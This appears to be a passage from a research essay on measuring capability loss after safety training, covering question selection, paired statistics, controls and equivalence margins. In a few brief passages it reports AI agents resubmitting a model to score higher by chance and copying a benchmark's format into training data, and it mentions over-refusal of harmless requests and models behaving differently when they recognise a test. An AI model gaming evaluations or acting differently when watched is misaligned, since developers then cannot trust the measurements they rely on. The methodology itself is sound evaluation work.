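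The learning rate η may matter even when the total push on behaviour, ηt over t updates, is the same. Training at ten times the rate for a tenth of the updates leaves ηt unchanged but makes the drift, η√t, about three times as large. By this measure, Han and colleagues' SFT run on Qwen3-4B-Instruct would have drifted nearly four times as far as the on-policy run, even though ηt was similar. It is uncertain whether this scaling applies to short LoRA runs like these.

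Safety training also differs from deleting grammar rules. Luo and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of sentence they fine-tuned it on. Safety data, however, rarely contains maths problems and may harm maths only indirectly, through habits such as refusing. When Luo and colleagues introduced new rules instead of only deleting old ones, the model forgot and relearned in a more complicated way, which they left for later work to analyse fully.

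None of these four studies tried to recover maths or instruction-following ability from a safety-tuned model. The safety studies by Huang, Xie, Han and their colleagues measured losses but didn't retrain the models or probe them for the lost skills. The closest evidence is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal-trained model refused fewer programming problems when the test software wrote the start of its response, so some of its programming ability had probably survived. Sheikh's drilled models also regained nearly all their maths ability after a few updates, but their later training wasn't safety training.

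Qwen-32B-instruct would be a natural comparison for a retraining test on s1.1-32B, because it never had the extra reasoning training. But that training used only 1,000 worked solutions, so Qwen-32B-instruct would also learn quickly. As with the bottom level of the grammar, a small difference in learning speed wouldn't show that the skill was gone. Probing both models and giving them partial solutions would help determine whether the skill was erased or only no longer used.

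A user gets the same wrong answer whether the skill is erased or only unused. Rewording the question or asking the model to show its reasoning might bring back an unused skill, although the grammar experiment shows that a prompt can fail even when the knowledge is intact. If the skill is erased, the user needs a different model.

Developers can try briefly training the model on maths before going back to the parent model, but they would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards. Jain and colleagues warn that refusals may also be a thin wrapper, which fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove.

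## How should a capability check be built to detect the loss?

A capability check compares a safety-tuned model with its parent to find out whether it has lost ability. Many checks would miss a moderate loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any safety-training method that clearly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, but they estimate that their check lets through falls of up to about 11 to 13 points. A more sensitive check would follow this procedure:

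1. Choose questions that the parent gets right 30–70% of the time, plus some that it almost always gets right.
2. Cover knowledge, long reasoning, instruction-following, code and open-ended chat.
3. Give both models the same prompts, sampling settings and token limits.
4. Compare the models question by question, over several answers and several training runs.
5. Train a control model for equally long on harmless data.
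6. Sort the failures by type.

### Choosing the questions

Testers can ask the parent model each candidate question ten times and keep those it gets right three to seven times, because scores on questions of this difficulty respond most to a small change in ability. The check also needs questions that the parent model reliably answers correctly, because safety training can damage those skills too, as it did with s1.1-32B's school arithmetic.

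Testers have to repeat the selection for each parent. *NOLLI* (2026) set the difficulty of its English and Korean puzzles using the results of one Qwen model. That model solved 55% of the medium-difficulty English cipher puzzles, but a DeepSeek model solved 91%. Chen and colleagues chose safety tests separately for each model, keeping only those on which the parent scored between 5% and 90%, but they used the same capability questions for every model.

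The parent's score needs to come from separate runs, not the ones used to choose the questions. If the parent has an 80% chance of getting a question right, it will still answer correctly in all four of four runs 41% of the time, and a tester might then count the question as mastered. If an unchanged model later scores 80% on such questions, it will seem to have lost 20 points.

The same error can hide a loss. A question that the parent has an 85% chance of getting right has an 18% chance of landing in the 30–70% band after ten attempts through bad luck. Scores on such questions will tend to rise on a second run, an effect called regression to the mean, and this rise could cancel out a real fall. To avoid this, testers should discard the selection scores and test the parent again.

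### Covering abilities that can fail separately

A model can do well on standard benchmarks and still write worse responses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that tend to cause misbehaviour, such as insecure code and incorrect advice. They tested capability with GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-8B's average score on the three rose by one point, but the share of its free-form responses that judge models rated coherent fell by 26.5 points.

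Open-ended chat therefore needs its own test. Comparing responses head-to-head with the parent model's would also detect the changes in length and coverage that CapTrack found. The check should include harmless requests that sound harmful, since ordinary prompts rarely provoke over-refusal.

The check should also report a separate score for each ability. Domingues and colleagues flag a model if its average over the three benchmarks falls by more than five points while misalignment rises. A model could lose 14 points on IFEval without triggering the flag if the other two scores stayed the same.

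### Fixing the test conditions

Any difference in prompts, temperature or token limits can look like an effect of safety training. Harmon and colleagues gave nearly all their models the same settings: a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a fixed answer format, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,000 tokens, which was enough. A low limit is risky for reasoning models, because a model that reasons at greater length after tuning will run out of tokens more often.

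Short response limits can be safe if the testers check what they cut off. Yuan allowed only 16 tokens in the routing task, where the right answer was a single label. At the worst point in training, the limit truncated six of 251 badly formed responses. None of the six could have been correct, because every valid label was three to six tokens long and had to come at the start of the response.

Testers should store every response in full and give each question a permanent number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for thousands of individual problems but didn't link them between test conditions, so it couldn't compare the conditions problem by problem. Its main comparison relied on three averages per condition.

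### Counting gains and losses separately

Harmon and colleagues sort questions by whether the model got them right before and after training. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer". The fall in the average score is only the difference between the two:

parent's score − tuned model's score = share right to wrong − share wrong to right

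Suppose a parent model and its tuned version both score 60% on 1,000 four-option questions. If 150 answers changed from right to wrong and 150 from wrong to right, the average would show no loss. But as Harmon and colleagues point out, learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

Some of these changes come from guessing. If a_before and a_after are the two scores and k is the number of options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that change from right to wrong by chance as

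(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The first factor is the parent's share of lucky guesses, and the second is the tuned model's error rate. In the example, their product is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or 5.3%. Subtracting it from the observed 15% leaves 9.7%. Since the parent really knew only 46.7% of the answers, the tuned model would have forgotten about a fifth of them.

This correction is usually too small because it assumes that the tuned model is no more likely to fail on questions the parent guessed than on others. If neither model knows the answer, the tuned model will guess wrong 75% of the time, not 40%. If an unchanged model knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses the rest, 53.3% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 10%, of its answers would change from right to wrong between two runs. The example's true loss would then be nearer 5% than 9.7%.

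Testers can avoid the formula by running the parent twice and counting how many answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of null test, along with positive controls, where the true effect is known. For a capability check, a positive control could be a copy of the parent that has been deliberately damaged slightly. A check isn't ready to use if it finds a loss between two runs of the parent or misses the loss in the damaged copy.

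### How many questions a check needs

Huang and colleagues' SafeChain results show how little a comparison of averages can detect. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the fall on a test with n questions is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. Dividing the fall by its standard error gives z, and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a handy rule for sensitivity, which is that a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies both to the scores reported by Huang and colleagues.

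| Benchmark | Questions | Fall after SafeChain | Standard error | z | Fall detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 198 | 7.1 points | 5.0 | 1.4 | 14 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.0 points | 12.2 | 0.8 | 34 points |

Only the smallest fall is significant. Combining the three tests gives a z of about 2.5, so the model probably did lose ability.

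A paired comparison could be much more informative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 guide to evaluation statistics, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

McNemar's test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The GPQA fall was a net loss of 14 questions. If 20 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, z would be 2.7, which is clearly significant. If 56 changed from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right, z would be only 1.4, which is not significant. The published percentages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

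Pairing also reduces the number of questions a check needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size d at the 5% level, the number is about

n = 7.85 × variance/d²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Suppose 12% of answers turn wrong and 7% turn right, a net fall of five points. The variance of the difference is 0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05², or 0.1875, so a paired test needs about 590 questions. An unpaired test of models that score around 50% has a variance of about 0.5 and needs about 1,570 questions per model.

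Those figures assume that most answers don't change. On questions that a model gets right half the time, two answers from the same model disagree half the time, so pairing single answers gains almost nothing. Asking each question several times and comparing the averages solves this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it away lets researchers detect differences several times smaller.

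The next table shows the effect on a check made up of mid-range questions. It assumes the parent's chances of success are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and that the true effect of tuning varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Answers per question from each model | Questions needed to detect a 5-point fall | Total answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
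| 4 | 440 | 1,770 |
| 8 | 260 | 2,050 |
| 16 | 160 | 2,620 |

Asking each question eight times takes about a third more computing than asking six times as many questions once each. The extra computing is usually worthwhile because suitable questions are scarcer than computing time.

### Repeating the training

A capability check needs more than one training run, because adding questions doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In Yuan's study, final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across eight runs that differed only in their random seed. A researcher with a single run could have reported a loss between 17 and 45 points.

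Yuan therefore calculates one interval for variation between questions and another for variation between training runs, and accepts a result only if both are satisfactory. The interval over questions has to group all eight models' answers to the same question. On the JSON task, five of the 160 questions accounted for 28 of the 45 lost answers, so treating all 1,280 answers as independent would make the interval too narrow.

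This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired questions, repeated answers and multiple comparisons. It also re-analyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

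### Adding a harmless control

Fine-tuning on almost anything can lower scores, including news articles and chemistry answers. A control model, trained for as long and with the same settings on harmless data, helps to separate this general damage from the effect of the safety data:

parent − tuned = (parent − control) + (control − tuned)

If the parent scores 60%, the control 54% and the tuned model 50%, six of the ten points users lose come from further training in general and four from something specific to the safety data.

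Domingues and colleagues trained controls for 12 of their 13 datasets, using the same prompts but with well-behaved responses. Refusal training needs a different control, because the well-behaved response to a harmful request is the refusal itself. That control has to use harmless requests, with responses about as long as the refusals.

A control model can also test a specific cause of the loss. For DirectRefusal, the control could be trained on harmless requests, each paired with an equally short fixed reasoning trace and a brief, helpful answer. If it lost as much mathematical ability as the refusal-trained model, the short trace would be a more likely cause than the refusals.

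### Sorting the failures

Two models can lose the same number of points for different reasons that need different fixes. Testers should label each failed response with the reason it failed, then compare the totals for each reason across the parent, the control and the tuned model.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The response reached the token limit or ended partway through | Reasoning has become too long or breaks off |
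| Refusal | The model declined a harmless request | Over-refusal |
| Broken format | The scoring program can't read the answer | The ability may be intact |
| Wrong answer | The response is complete and readable but incorrect | The model has lost the ability or uses it less well |
| Missing reasoning | The reasoning trace is absent or empty | The model has learned to skip its reasoning |

Testers should record missing reasoning for every response, including correct ones, since a model can skip its reasoning and still get easy questions right.

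Yuan fixed the rules for sorting responses before the main experiment. The scoring program checked first whether a response had a valid format, then whether it matched the reference answer exactly, and then whether it matched after ignoring harmless differences such as "1" for "Item 1". It counted any remaining response as a content error. Of the 45 answers lost on the JSON task, 35 named the wrong company, seven called the wrong tool and only three had a broken format, so more lenient scoring would not have recovered many of them.

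Automatic judges can misclassify a loss of ability as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of the models replied with a single character. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe.

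Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked for incoherent text by measuring perplexity, or how improbable the text was under GPT-2, an older model. Perplexity alone isn't enough, because a model that answers every question with the same polite refusal still writes fluent text. Someone should also read a sample of responses from each category.

### Showing that a loss is small

A model may have lost ability even when a test finds no significant difference. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test will never detect a difference. The drop in AIME score after SafeChain was not significant, but the 90% interval for the change runs from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 10.

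To show that a loss is small, testers have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept. This is the equivalence margin, m. The usual method, two one-sided tests, declares the models equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. For the safety tax only the lower limit matters, so the condition is

observed loss + 1.645 × SE < m

A small test has a large standard error, so it fails under this rule but would pass under a significance test.

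Yuan used a margin of five points, the largest loss that would count as acceptable. Extraction passed, with an interval over questions from −1.80 to +0.86. For JSON output, the interval ran from −5.31 to −1.95. The loss is probably real because the whole interval is below zero, but the test couldn't show that it was acceptable because the interval extends past −5.

A real difference can also be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* used paired tests and found score differences between English and Korean puzzles in four models, all under five points. Every model that scored well above the minimum passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. That margin would be far too wide for a check on safety training, because most of the losses that Huang and colleagues found after SafeChain would fall within it.

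Choosing the margin is a matter of judgement, but smaller margins require many more questions. If 19% of answers change and there is no true loss, a paired test needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss. Ruling out a three-point loss takes about 1,300 questions, and a one-point loss about 11,700. A five-point margin is stricter on mid-range questions than on a test where the parent scores 90%, because a loss of ability that lowers the mid-range score by five points would lower the score on that test by only about two.

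Variation between training runs can also be too large for a check to use a small margin. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared two fine-tuning methods over eight pairs of runs. On Spider, a database-query task, the average difference was only 0.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64, too wide to show that the methods differed by less than two points.

If nobody set a margin in advance, testers can still report the largest loss that fits the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls this an exclusion bound and doesn't treat it as proof of equivalence, because researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can always find one that passes. It also warns that small effects may add up over repeated rounds. If each of five rounds of safety training lowered the score by two points, every round would pass a check that allows a five-point loss from the previous version, but the model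 would have lost ten points in total. Developers should therefore also compare each new version with the original parent.

### What researchers check in practice

| Study | Capability questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 300 from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K, 200 from IFEval | Reject the method if the tuned model's 95% interval lies wholly below the parent's |
| Domingues and colleagues | Samples from ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval | Flag an average fall of more than five points if misalignment also rises |
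| Han and colleagues | GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and IFEval | No fixed threshold; 95% intervals over questions |
| Yuan | 160 for each of three tasks | Accept if both 90% intervals lie within five points and at least seven of eight runs do too |

Chen and colleagues' rule is lenient because it detects a loss only when two separate intervals don't overlap. For two models with similar standard errors, the difference must reach a z of about 2.8 instead of 1.96. IFEval scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of their ten alignment failures, and GSM8K fell by 10 points for another, yet all six passed the check. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

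Pairing each prompt's results from before and after fine-tuning could have provided more information from the same 200 IFEval prompts. If 36 responses got worse and 16 got better, the score would fall by ten points, with a paired z of 2.8. That would be strong evidence of a loss, but the model would still pass the check.

A noisy check becomes less reliable when developers use it many times. Chen and colleagues' AI agents proposed 1,601 methods, and in 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten cases, the training data copied a benchmark's format, including IFEval's in at least one case. Chen and colleagues excluded these methods, but a search without them can still favour models that scored well by luck. Developers should therefore test the final model on a second set of capability questions that they did not use to choose it.

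Han and colleagues describe some of their models as matching the parent or a rival method because the scores lie within the 95% interval. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, that interval can extend seven points either way, so a substantial loss could still count as a match. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and they say their intervals exclude variation between training runs.

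System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, usually give scores for the released model but not for the same model just before safety training, so readers generally can't calculate a safety tax from them.

### A specimen check for a mid-sized open model

Suppose a developer wants to test a new refusal dataset on an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters, and would accept a loss of up to five points on mid-range questions. The check could look like this:

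| Ability | Source of questions | Number | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro and GPQA | 350 mid-range, 100 mastered | Correct option, chosen after free reasoning |
| Long reasoning | MATH-500 and past competition papers | 350 mid-range, 100 mastered | Final answer |
| Instruction-following | New prompts with two to four instructions each | 350 mid-range, 100 mastered | A program checks every instruction |
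| Code | Programming-contest problems | 350 mid-range, 100 mastered | Hidden test cases |
| Open-ended chat | Ordinary requests from users | 1,100 | Share of comparisons won against the parent |

The developer first asks the parent each candidate question ten times, uses the scores to select questions, and then discards those scores. The parent answers every selected question eight more times. The developer then trains five safety-tuned models and five harmless controls with different random seeds. Each of these ten models answers every selected question twice. Outside chat, this comes to about 50,000 answers. For chat, a judge model compares the tuned model's response with the parent's in both orders, and the developer records response length and refusals.

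If the training causes no loss, each ability has about a 95% chance of passing the comparison over questions, and all five together have about a 77% chance. Scores must also be similar enough across the five training runs. The interval over runs would be about ±2.2 points if scores varied as little as in Yuan's extraction task, but over ±7 points if they varied as much as in the routing task. In the latter case, the developer would need more runs before drawing a conclusion.

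Suppose the long-reasoning score then falls by eight points, the control falls by five, and most of the new failures are cut-offs. Any training of this kind would have caused most of this loss. The developer could try a lower learning rate or longer reasoning traces in the safety data before testing whether brief retraining restores the skill. If scores on mastered questions also fall by several points, a small, uniform loss of ability doesn't fully explain the drop.

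### Changes for a frontier model

Mid-range questions are harder to find for the strongest models, which already answer most public benchmark questions correctly. Their developers need private problems, large programming projects and multi-step tasks that use software tools. These are expensive to write and run, so a check may have only a hundred of them. If the developer runs each one 16 times, the check could detect a fall of about six points under the assumptions used above.

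Laboratories often mix safety data with training for reasoning and helpfulness, so there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in lacking safety training. The developer could save a copy of the model before the mixed stage and train two short branches from it, one with the safety data and one with harmless data in its place. Training five full-sized copies of each branch to measure how much results vary between random seeds would cost too much, but repeated runs on a smaller model from the same family could give a rough estimate.

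A capability check should include some questions that come from real use and look like ordinary requests, because highly capable models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Chen and colleagues' agents, working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, rejected training methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Finally, deployed models often have separate classifiers that block suspicious requests. The developer should run the check once on the model alone, to measure the effect of training, and once on the complete product. The first test can't detect the loss when a classifier blocks a chemistry student's harmless question before it reaches the model.
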